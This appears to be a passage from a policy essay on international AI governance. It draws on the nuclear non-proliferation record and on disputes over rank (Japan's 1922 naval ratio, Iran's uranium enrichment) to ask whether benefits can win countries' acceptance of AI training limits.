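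None of these experiments was about AI. Most concerned land, holy places or historic rights rather than status, so status might be easier to trade. The Iranians' answers about respect are the closest link between those subjects and status.

### When each payment adds to the insult

The invented example can show how much an offensive payment might matter. With secure access and no voting seat, B needed a transfer (T) of 65, of which 25 made up for its lower rank. Suppose now that every unit B receives adds k units of insult. B's participation condition becomes

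60 + T − 25 − kT ≥ 100

so the smallest transfer it will accept is

T = 65/(1 − k)

With the voting seat, which cuts the original loss of standing from 25 to 5, the figure is 45/(1 − k).

| Insult per unit paid (k) | Price without a seat | Price with a seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 87 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 650 | 450 |
| 1 or more | No price | No price |

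At k = 0.5 the price doubles, because half of every payment only offsets the offence it causes. At k = 1 the offence cancels the whole benefit of each unit paid, so no payment is enough. Above k = 1, a larger offer makes B less willing to sign.

A would pay only up to about 50. The deal with a seat therefore fails once k reaches 0.1, long before money becomes useless. A little resentment can prevent an agreement that had only a small margin. The seat might also reduce k, since a payment between partners may be less offensive than one from a superior, but the formula does not include this effect.

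The experiments do not provide a value for k, because each compared one benefit with none and did not vary the amount. Suppose A offers 10 and B becomes less willing to sign, as if it had lost 10. It may be that k is 2, in which case A should stop offering money. Or any payment may cause a fixed insult of 20, in which case B's price without a seat would be 85 and A should have offered more. Absolutists say that no sum would be enough, but researchers would have to offer several very different sums to find out if they mean it. For AI, they could describe the same training limit to everyone while varying the payment and whether the country had a vote.

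### From individuals to governments

Even a reliable value of k for citizens would not be the value for their government. Officials have advisers, time to reconsider and responsibility for the consequences. They may also react differently to a loss of status. Renshon tested this with senior political and military leaders on a Harvard executive programme and a matched group of people from the Boston area. Some participants first faced a threat to their own status. All of them then played a game with real money in which they had to decide when to stop investing in a losing cause. Overall, the threat had no statistically significant effect, but less powerful participants wasted considerably more money after the threat, while powerful ones were largely unaffected.

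This gives some reason to expect leaders to be calmer than the people in the surveys. But the game tested whether players would keep putting money into a failing investment, and the status at risk was their own. A minister who stays calm when his own status is threatened may still refuse a deal that would lower his country's.

For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to compare leaders with their publics. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from 2006. Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, wanted Israel to apologise for 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once the group recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Ginges and colleagues take these statements as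 evidence that symbolic concessions can open the way to a settlement. However, each man asked the other side to move first and promised only talks or a deal on unspecified terms in return.

Public feeling can still constrain leaders who do not share it. Ginges and colleagues point to the Palestinian election of 2006, in which Hamas won 44% of the vote to Fatah's 41% and took 57% of the seats in parliament. A few voters angry about a peace deal could have changed the result. In the Iranian study, participants who held a sacred value about the nuclear programme tended to be closer to the regime than the others, so Dehghani and colleagues think they may matter more than their 14% share of the sample suggests. That share is uncertain because the participants were volunteers. More than four-fifths were men, about three-quarters had a degree, and only 56% lived in Iran.

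A minority of this kind also helps a government that wants more in return for signing. Its negotiators can truthfully say that signing would cause an uproar at home, which the other side will believe more readily than a claim about the government's own feelings. Ward's hardliners and the sceptic's bargainers may therefore both be present in the same country, with the bargainers citing the hardliners' anger as evidence in negotiations.

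## The nuclear record: Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Several AI proposals take as their model Atoms for Peace, an American programme that, as first proposed, asked almost nothing of the countries receiving nuclear technology. It is usually remembered as a bargain. In a series of blog posts on its lessons for AI, Sophia Hatz and a co-author describe countries accepting oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology, which fits the arrangements of the 1970s better than the original proposal.

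In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, hand over part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. The agency would guard what it received and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan would restrain the nuclear powers, which could no longer make bombs from the material they had handed over. Eisenhower didn't ask the countries receiving material from the agency to renounce nuclear weapons.

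He also saw an advantage in being able to start the work before anyone agreed on inspections. The first contributions would be small, so governments could make them "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating a worldwide system of control. He expected nuclear knowledge to reach other countries eventually, "possibly all others", so sharing some of it seemed less of a loss. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, adds that the initiative was also meant to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from weapons, and shape the new world order. A donor with these aims has reason to share quickly, even if it gets no restraint in return.

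The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the US government from sharing nuclear technology even with close allies. The 1954 Act permitted agreements with other countries if the recipient guaranteed not to use what it received for weapons. Many of the early agreements covered a small research reactor and the fuel to run it. Other suppliers followed. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, counts more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000.

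The United Nations approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later, in October 1956, and it began operating the next year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its fissile bank never became significant, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with countries they chose. The Agency adopted its first system of safeguards only in 1961. Until then, some suppliers had relied on a promise from the recipient, while others had kept their own inspection rights.

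### The treaty's exchange

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned these arrangements into something closer to a bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material (Article III). Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits members to help others develop it if they are able to. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

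This limit is unequal as written, and the two sides' obligations also differ in how precise they are. Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted plutonium, but nobody can say exactly when a supplier has helped enough. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine Asterisk that the disarmament clause has no timeline.

Article IV may make the exchange easier to accept because it treats access to technology as a right that members already have, so a government can take the help without appearing to have traded its consent for it. The same wording gives the government a grievance if suppliers later refuse, and Iran has relied on it in claiming a right to enrich uranium.

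The treaty was weak at first. Robichaud calls it "more signal than barrier". France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. A country that stayed out could still buy nuclear technology if it accepted safeguards on the items it bought. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) recounts that the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities in 1978, and that the main group of supplier countries followed in 1992. So for 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, a country could often buy nuclear technology without accepting the treaty's limits.

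The treaty originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up the chance to make a later renewal conditional on disarmament. Some people now propose AI limits with an expiry date, which would preserve this kind of leverage.

### How India used CIRUS

The plutonium in India's first nuclear explosion came from a reactor that Canada supplied for research. In 1956 Canada agreed to build the 40-megawatt reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, as foreign aid. The United States sold India the heavy water needed to sustain the reactor's chain reaction, and the name CIRUS reflects both countries' contributions. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so India could fuel it without an enrichment plant. Miller notes that specialists have generally considered heavy-water reactors among the best for producing weapons plutonium.

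India promised both suppliers that it would use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, but neither arrangement provided for inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India had its own plant at Trombay for separating plutonium from the used fuel. In 1971 Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used this plutonium in an explosion. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case.

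On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and maintained that it had kept its promise. That reading was defensible at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both studied nuclear explosions for excavation, and Article V of the NPT promised members the benefits of peaceful explosions. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the CIRUS reactor, the plutonium and the people who knew how to use them. It ran the reactor until 2010.

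India's case is evidence of what happens when a supplier attaches a vague condition to a benefit it cannot take back. It is poor evidence that offering benefits in exchange for restraint will fail, because India had never agreed to give up nuclear weapons and had refused to join the NPT. India also had capable scientists and might have built a suitable reactor without help, though probably later.

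Suppliers responded by tightening the rules. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American intelligence predicted that ten more countries could acquire nuclear weapons. According to Robichaud, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since, and South Africa dismantled its own. The new rules came too late for CIRUS, and some recipients saw them as a change to the terms of a bargain they had already accepted.

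### What recipients received

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides training, equipment and expert advice, much of it for cancer treatment, farming and water management. In the early 2020s its target for voluntary contributions was about €90 million a year, or about €600,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries and territories it served. The programme can matter a great deal to a country with few radiotherapy machines, but the sum is small for a treaty that covers nearly every country.

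Funding for technical cooperation is also less secure than funding for safeguards. IAEA members must contribute to the Agency's regular budget, which pays for most of the safeguards, whereas technical cooperation depends largely on voluntary contributions. Poorer members have long complained about this difference.

Many countries also never got the abundant electricity that Eisenhower described. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes, while the NPT has 191 signatories. Cost was part of the reason, and suppliers were not wholly to blame. But a government that signed in 1968 expecting cheap power might reasonably feel that it had received little. Countries promised a share of AI's benefits could be disappointed in the same way, because nobody can yet measure those benefits.

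Suppliers' caution about exporting nuclear technology caused a separate dispute. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors, or recover plutonium from used fuel, can also produce material for bombs. Some American writers therefore call Article IV a loophole, while governments that are denied such plants can call the denial a breach of the treaty. Miller recounts that in the 1970s the United States wholly or partly succeeded in stopping exports of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in getting stricter safeguards on those exports.

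One part of Eisenhower's plan eventually reappeared. In 2019 the IAEA took delivery of low-enriched uranium for a reserve in Kazakhstan, from which eligible countries can buy fuel if their usual suppliers fail to deliver. The reserve is a kind of access guarantee, but it would be hard to copy for AI because a stored model would soon be out of date, whereas stored uranium remains useful for decades.

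More aid might not have satisfied the critics. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. Their support for an equal rule is some evidence that they care about equal status. But they also had good reason to fear a nuclear war between other countries, so security could explain the vote just as well.

### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

India's test raised the question of whether civilian nuclear help generally leads to weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) concluded that it does. Countries with more civilian cooperation agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. This was true even of help that suppliers tend to consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, and Fuhrmann wrote that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

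The reasoning behind such findings is that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper. A country that already has reactors and physicists may respond to a threat by building a bomb, even if the same threat would not have led it to start a programme from nothing.

The main difficulty is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann himself found that they favour allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favour other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier may want a bomb for that reason alone, and a government that already wants one has a motive to sign civilian agreements. The number of agreements is also a crude measure of help received. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor.

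Four critics debated Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, published a book the same year arguing that the danger came from a much narrower class of "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Fuhrmann kept to his view in his 2012 book, subtitled to say that Atoms for Peace programmes "cause nuclear insecurity". Miller reports that Fuhrmann separates the agreements by type in the book and still finds a link between nuclear energy agreements and the pursuit of weapons. Applied to AI, Kroenig's account implies that a provider could share a good deal as long as it withheld a few critical technologies, while Fuhrmann's implies that even a training course would carry some risk.

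In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA itself. They found that proliferation was associated with the Agency's help on the fuel cycle, the steps from preparing uranium to handling used fuel. This is awkward for the IAEA because it also conducts the inspections. However, a government planning a bomb would be especially likely to request this kind of help, so the intention to build one may have preceded the aid.

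Miller studied only power reactors, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, his main data record whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. He also compared the countries that sought weapons to see which succeeded. The numbers of new weapons programmes in the table are calculated from his percentages.

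| Outcome | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons programmes, counting only working reactors | 1 in 592 country-years (0.17%) | 14 in 5,606 (0.25%) |
| New weapons programmes, also counting reactors under construction | 4 in 780 (0.51%) | 11 in 5,418 (0.20%) |
| Countries that sought a bomb and got one | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| The same, if North Korea counts as having an energy programme | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

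Whether energy programmes appear to raise the risk of weapons programmes depends on how a few cases are counted. For example, Iran is one of the four cases in the second row, although it had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began. Wealth and industry also matter, because a rich industrial country is better able to build both power stations and bombs. After adjusting for them, Miller estimates that an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect, while industrial capacity raises the odds about sevenfold. The estimated effect of an energy programme was negative in seven of his nine main models and was not statistically significant in any of them.

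With so few weapons programmes, a real but moderate effect could easily go undetected, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. The order of events supports his argument. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had begun an energy programme before they pursued weapons, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when it did so. France, South Korea, Taiwan and others began building power reactors after their weapons programmes had started. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons.

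Miller and Fuhrmann could both be largely right. Miller excludes research reactors from his measure because the current policy debate is about power stations. But CIRUS was a research reactor, and so was the French-supplied reactor that Israel used for its weapons. A finding that power stations rarely lead to bombs therefore offers little reassurance about supplying research reactors.

### Aid, alliances and pressure

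Miller attributes the weak link to politics. Power reactors are easy to see, usually come with safeguards, and involve regular foreign purchases that intelligence agencies can watch. They also make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. When Miller wrote, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. As early as 1957, American officials wrote in a National Security Council report that they expected American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology to help win acceptance for safeguards.

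On this account, a reactor restrained its owner mainly because the owner could lose its fuel supply. A cash payment would not have worked the same way, but hosted access to AI models might, because a provider can also cut it off. However, the threat of losing fuel does little to restrain a government that doesn't much want electricity. Iraq, Israel and North Korea all hid important parts of their weapons programmes without an energy programme as cover. Miller calls his evidence for these restraints preliminary.

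Military alliances are harder to separate from aid, because the same countries often received both. Robichaud describes the American and Soviet arrangements with their allies as transactional, in that a country that wanted protection had to give up its nuclear ambitions. South Korea and Taiwan received protection, nuclear technology and heavy pressure from the United States, and no statistical method can determine how much each contributed to the outcome in a single country. Miller's models adjust for whether a country had a nuclear-armed ally, but not for whether that ally threatened to leave.

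Protection is also a benefit that can be offered in exchange for restraint, and it makes up for lost security more directly than reactors or money could. The nuclear record may therefore support offering benefits for restraint, but it gives little support to offering technology as the benefit. AI providers would have to consider which threats a country that accepts limits expects to face, and whether they are willing to defend it.

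Some countries needed neither aid nor an ally to forgo nuclear weapons. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the region. Each gave up the option of a bomb in return for its neighbours doing the same, under a rule that treated them all equally. Robichaud thinks the global norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, export controls or sanctions. He also thinks most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided they didn't want the bomb. If so, NPT membership is weak evidence of how much countries must be offered to forgo nuclear weapons, because most members would not have chosen to acquire them anyway.

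A few later deals come closer to a test, since the recipient gave up something specific. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine surrendered the nuclear weapons left on their territory in exchange for economic and security assistance. Ukraine received fuel for its power stations, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so it gave up less than it seems, but its experience will not encourage other governments to give up a source of power in return for promises.

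North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme, and a consortium led by the United States agreed to supply power reactors. According to Miller, construction of the reactors began in 2002 and was suspended in 2003. By then the United States had accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The freeze had lasted about eight years, which was an achievement, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Both sides had reason to complain of bad faith, and the agreement was easier to abandon because work on the reactors was slow and the freeze covered only the plutonium route to a bomb.

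A more successful exchange came in 2009, when the United Arab Emirates promised not to make its own nuclear fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes a similar agreement with Taiwan, and the American State Department's unease when people called such terms the "Gold Standard". The UAE had no fuel programme to close, so it gave up only the option of starting one. It also obtained a promise that no other non-nuclear state in the Middle East would get more favourable terms. That clause protected the UAE's position among its neighbours, and restricted the United States only if it wanted to offer one of them a better deal.

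A provider can ask for less when recipients can turn to other suppliers. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* warns that refusing an agreement may send the recipient to a competitor, with no gain for non-proliferation. Nuclear suppliers partly solved this problem by agreeing on common export rules. A similar solution for AI would need both China and the United States to cooperate, unless the American lead were large enough to make Chinese models a poor substitute.

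### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers theories of strategic competition, warnings about what fails, and examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously. This is a sensible reason to study the history, but it does not show that a particular nuclear bargain would work for AI.

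Proponents most want to copy the nuclear regime's control over a scarce input, which for AI is advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that smugglers have already moved many controlled chips into China and that Chinese firms may eventually catch up. Hatz adds, from the works she reviewed, that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. In one of those works, Mauricio Baker argues more optimistically that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

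Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology did not supply a clear line between peaceful and military use. Most proliferation crises involved disagreement about where the line was, as with India's "peaceful" explosion, and governments adopted the rules they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. This weakens the common objection that AI has no weapons-grade threshold. Still, nuclear negotiators could measure enrichment and weigh plutonium, whereas AI negotiators would also be arguing about what to measure.

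The analogy is weakest on how much countries would have to give up. The NPT asked them to give up nuclear weapons but left them free to generate electricity. A strict AI limit would stop a country from training general models that it might want for medicine, business and defence. AI Frontiers also argues that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, at least short of superintelligence. If so, every improvement beyond the limit would have some value to the country that gave it up. In the terms of the bargaining example, the gap between unrestricted development and permitted access is likely to be much wider for AI. If most governments accepted nuclear limits in return for little because they had little use for a bomb, an AI agreement would probably need to offer more.

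An AI agreement might not have as long to improve as the NPT did. Robichaud finds the NPT's weak start encouraging because its rules became much stronger over three decades, as governments reacted to India's test and Iraq's secret programme. CIRUS also suggests that later rules do little about benefits a provider has already handed over, so it would be safer to settle the inspections before delivering chips or weights, even if that delayed the agreement.

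In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. According to Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The NPT also locked in a lead, but by then both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore favoured the countries with the most power to wreck it. An AI limit that favoured only the United States would be closer to the Baruch Plan, and one that favoured both the United States and China would be closer to the NPT.

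Hatz and her co-author suggest basing an AI agreement on what they call "if-then commitments" instead. Developers could keep improving their models until tests showed a dangerous ability that the parties had defined in advance, and the agreed restrictions would then apply. This would give up fewer of AI's ordinary benefits than a fixed limit on training, and the same trigger could apply to every country. But the leading developers would normally reach the trigger first. If they could then continue under special safeguards while others had to stop, the agreement would still create two classes of country. The approach also depends on tests that reliably detect dangerous abilities, and Hatz and her co-author say that verifying the safety of advanced AI is currently very difficult.

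## Three disputes over rank: Japan, Iran and India

Japan, Iran and India each objected to a rule that placed them below other countries, and other governments offered each something in return for accepting it. Japan accepted the offer in 1922 and gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Iran has refused most offers since 2006, and the one substantial agreement it carried out broke down after the United States left. India accepted terms that also exempted it from part of the rule, and that agreement is still in force.

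| Offer | What the state would get | Did it change the ranking? | What the state accepted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | A freeze on Pacific fortifications; the battleship *Mutsu* | No | A battle fleet 60% as large as the American or British one | Until the end of 1936 |
| Iran, 2006 and 2008 | Power reactors, guaranteed fuel, trade | Only later, once Iran had regained other countries' confidence | Nothing | – |
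| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief; limited uranium enrichment at home | Partly, and the special limits would expire | Tight limits and extra inspections | The US left in 2018; Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
| Iran, 2025 and February 2026 | Fuel from a regional consortium, then free fuel | No | Nothing | – |
| Iran, June 2026 | Waived sanctions; talks about a reconstruction fund | Left for later talks | Dilution of its enriched uranium, at a minimum | It soon unravelled |
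| India, 2005–2008 | Nuclear fuel and technology | Yes, in part | Inspections of civilian reactors, but no limit on weapons | Still in force |

### Japan and the naval ratio

The Washington conference of 1921–22 limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan keep them in the ratio 5:5:3. The final treaty allowed the first two countries 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, according to EBSCO's summary. Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten of theirs. Its strategists doubted that six would be enough to win the Pacific battle that the Japanese and American navies were both planning for, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

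Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, therefore asked for a concession that would make a smaller fleet more effective. In Article XIX the three powers agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific as they were. The freeze covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Tadashi Nakatani describes the article as compensation for the "inferior" ratio. The United States gave up little. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes believed, correctly, that Congress would not pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime anyway. Without such bases the American fleet would struggle to operate near Japan early in a war, so the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Like the idle chips in the bargaining example, the concession was worth much more to the recipient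 than to the giver.

Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship the Americans had wanted it to scrap. In return, the United States finished two battleships it would otherwise have scrapped, and Britain built two new ones. All three tonnage limits rose by 5% from Hughes's original figures. Japan therefore had a stronger fleet than under the first proposal, but its rank was the same.

Kato had practical reasons to accept. Nakatani mentions good relations with the United States and the state of Japan's finances, and The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that the treaty would also make the Americans reduce their fleet. Kato was a full admiral and the navy minister, which helped him override the protests of naval officers in his delegation.

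Some Americans thought Japan had won. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) reproduces an article that calls the argument over the ratio "merely a cloud of dust" concealing Japan's real strategic aim. The critic thought Japan had outwitted the Americans and so had reason to exaggerate its cunning, but the article is a useful early example of the suspicion that a complaint about rank is really a bargaining tactic.

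The complaint did not fade once Japan had its compensation, which suggests it was more than a tactic. According to Nakatani, dissenters in the navy began to challenge the treaty in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan won equality in submarines there, but not in heavy cruisers. In October 1934 it demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for every major naval power, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. British ministers suggested a compromise that would recognise Japan's equal status in principle, while each country declared a building programme that kept the fleets roughly as they were. The compromise failed, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. On 15 January 1936, at another conference in London, Admiral Nagano asked again for the common limit. The other delegations explained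 their objections, and Japan withdrew, according to Papers Past's *IMPASSE REACHED*.

When the Washington Treaty expired at the end of 1936, the freeze on fortifications ended too. Japan had given up this compensation to escape the ratio, which suggests that rank mattered a great deal. In 1936 a Japanese spokesman, quoted in a newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, blamed the breakdown on the other powers' refusal of equality, but said "We do not want, and do not mean, to build up to" the British and American level. Taken literally, Japan wanted a right it did not plan to use. But in 1937 it began building battleships far larger than the 35,000 tons the Washington Treaty had allowed. The spokesman also said that American shipbuilding was causing uneasiness in Japan, which is a complaint about security.

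Naval parity would also have given Japan superiority in Asia. *ISOLATION*, a London commentary of January 1936 on Papers Past, pointed out that Japan kept its whole fleet in its own waters, where the existing ratio already made it "quite impregnable", while the United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had interests all over the world. According to a French newspaper, the real question was whether Japan would be "mistress of Asia". After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, its leaders had more reason to expect American opposition, and a fleet that could protect the home islands may no longer have been enough for their plans.

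Domestic politics had also changed. Kato died in 1923. According to EBSCO, the military gained power after a failed right-wing revolt in May 1932, and Japan left the League of Nations the following year when the League condemned its conduct in Manchuria. The campaign against the naval treaties peaked in July 1934. These events resemble Ward's account, in which foreign refusals strengthen hardliners at home, except that Japan's hardliners wanted territory as well as recognition.

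The capital-ship ratio and the freeze on fortifications that compensated Japan for it were the same in 1934 as in 1922, so neither can explain by itself why Japan accepted the treaty and later rejected it. The freeze eased the navy's worry about defence enough for a government that wanted cooperation. But that government could not use it to answer opponents who objected to being ranked third, and the freeze was less useful to a government that wanted to expand.

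### Iran and enrichment at home

Iran's dispute is about uranium *enrichment*, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. The centrifuges that do this can produce both power-reactor fuel, usually below 5% uranium-235, and weapons material, at about 90%. Other countries have several times offered Iran reactors and fuel if it stopped enriching. Iran responds by citing its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other treaty members without nuclear weapons, including Japan and Brazil, also enrich uranium.

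Part of Iran's distrust of foreign fuel comes from Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company. In 1974 the Shah lent $1 billion to build Eurodif's plant, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not then interested in nuclear power. A long legal fight followed, and *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025) reports that France did not repay the money until 1991. Iran remained an indirect shareholder through a French holding company, but FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* confirms that it never received any enriched uranium.

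Iran cancelled first, so this was not simply a supplier breaking its word. But Iranian officials say that France withheld the uranium under American pressure, and that they can never again rely only on foreign suppliers.

In 2006 Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States offered to help Iran build modern power reactors, with legally binding guarantees of fuel and a reserve in case deliveries stopped. The package also included trade and civil aircraft, but Iran would have to suspend enrichment first. A revised version in 2008 promised that Iran would eventually be treated like any other treaty member without nuclear weapons, once other countries were confident that its programme was peaceful. Iran kept enriching uranium despite both offers. The promise of equal treatment was real, but it had no date, and the countries making it would decide when Iran had met that condition.

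The 2015 agreement gave Iran relief from sanctions and let it keep enriching uranium at home, in exchange for tight limits. Iran could run about 5,000 of its simplest centrifuges for ten years and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. According to Nephew and Clawson, it could have expanded its programme after fifteen years. Iran had earlier turned down reactors and guaranteed fuel when it would have had to stop enriching, but it accepted this agreement, which let it continue. This looks like what a government that cares most about standing would do.

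But much else changed between 2008 and 2015. New sanctions had badly damaged Iran's oil exports and banking, and Iranians had elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who promised to settle the dispute. The programme had also grown to about 19,000 installed centrifuges, so Iran had more to bargain with and more to lose by stopping. A government that wanted to remain able to build a bomb later would also have preferred the 2015 terms to the 2008 ones. Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 (Davenport 2026, *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*), so how long the terms would have satisfied Iran is unknown.

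In May 2025 the two governments discussed a consortium again. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi proposed one with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credits the idea to Oman. The Americans then proposed their own version. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reports that they would help Iran get power reactors and negotiate the construction of enrichment plants run by a group of countries in the region. Iran could enrich at low levels in the meantime, but would have to stop once the benefits began arriving.

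Joint control might let both sides claim success, according to Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025). Washington could say that Iran was not allowed its own enrichment programme, and Tehran could say that enrichment in Iran had continued. Vague wording could hide a lot, but not the plant's location. The Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering, but that one outside was "doomed to fail". Nephew and Clawson argue that a plant inside Iran would be dangerous whoever ran it, because Iran could seize it.

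Iran could have been the formal equal of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in a consortium abroad. Its refusal suggests that equality among the partners was not enough, though Iran would also have given up a capability those partners lacked. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the American plan on 4 June 2025. "Who are you to decide whether Iran should have enrichment?" he asked, in Dawn's report of the speech. He also argued that without enrichment Iran would need fuel from the United States, which might attach dozens of conditions. He was objecting on grounds of both standing and security of supply, and the speech does not show which mattered more. Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

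The clearest offer of a material benefit came in Geneva on 26 February 2026, when the American envoy Steve Witkoff offered Iran free nuclear fuel. Witkoff said the Iranians called it "an assault on our dignity", Davenport reports. Other American officials described the offer as a test of whether Iran wanted only a civilian programme, and one said the Iranians "twisted themselves into pretzels" to defend enrichment as a matter of national pride, according to The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the meeting, so these accounts come from officials who were defending a decision to go to war, though Khamenei's speech makes the Iranian reply sound plausible.

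American officials also disagree about what Iran would have had to give up. Witkoff spoke of a ten-year halt to enrichment, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. Iran International quotes the White House press secretary as saying that Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently, in return for fuel, sanctions relief and American investment in a joint civilian programme. Refusing a ten-year halt would be stronger evidence of pride or military plans than refusing a permanent one.

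Witkoff concluded that "all they really wanted to do was enrich". But a government could have several reasons to refuse free fuel. Davenport emphasises sovereignty and Iran's distrust of the United States, which had abandoned one agreement and bombed Iran during negotiations over another, and whose Congress could have blocked the fuel. Nephew and Clawson think Iran's leaders also hoped to keep the option of a weapon. Iran does not seem to find importing fuel offensive in itself, because it already buys Russian fuel for its power station at Bushehr. It refused to let foreign fuel replace its own enrichment. A country might likewise be glad to use another country's AI models but refuse to close its own laboratories in exchange.

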